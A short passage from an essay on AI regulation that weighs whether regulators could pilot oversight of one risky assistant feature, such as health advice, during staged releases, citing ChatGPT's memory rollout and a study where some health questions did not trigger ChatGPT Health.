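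Defenders of sandboxes could reply that a regulator could supervise one risky feature, such as health advice or the version for teenagers, in one country before a wider release, rather than the whole assistant. Providers already release features in stages for their own reasons. OpenAI gave its new version of ChatGPT's memory to paying American users first, and a regulator could have used the weeks before the wider release to compare answers with and without it.

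The regulator would have to define the feature by what users ask rather than by the product's name. A pilot limited to ChatGPT Health would miss medical questions that don't activate it. In Pu and colleagues' test, some questions about other people's health failed to activate it.
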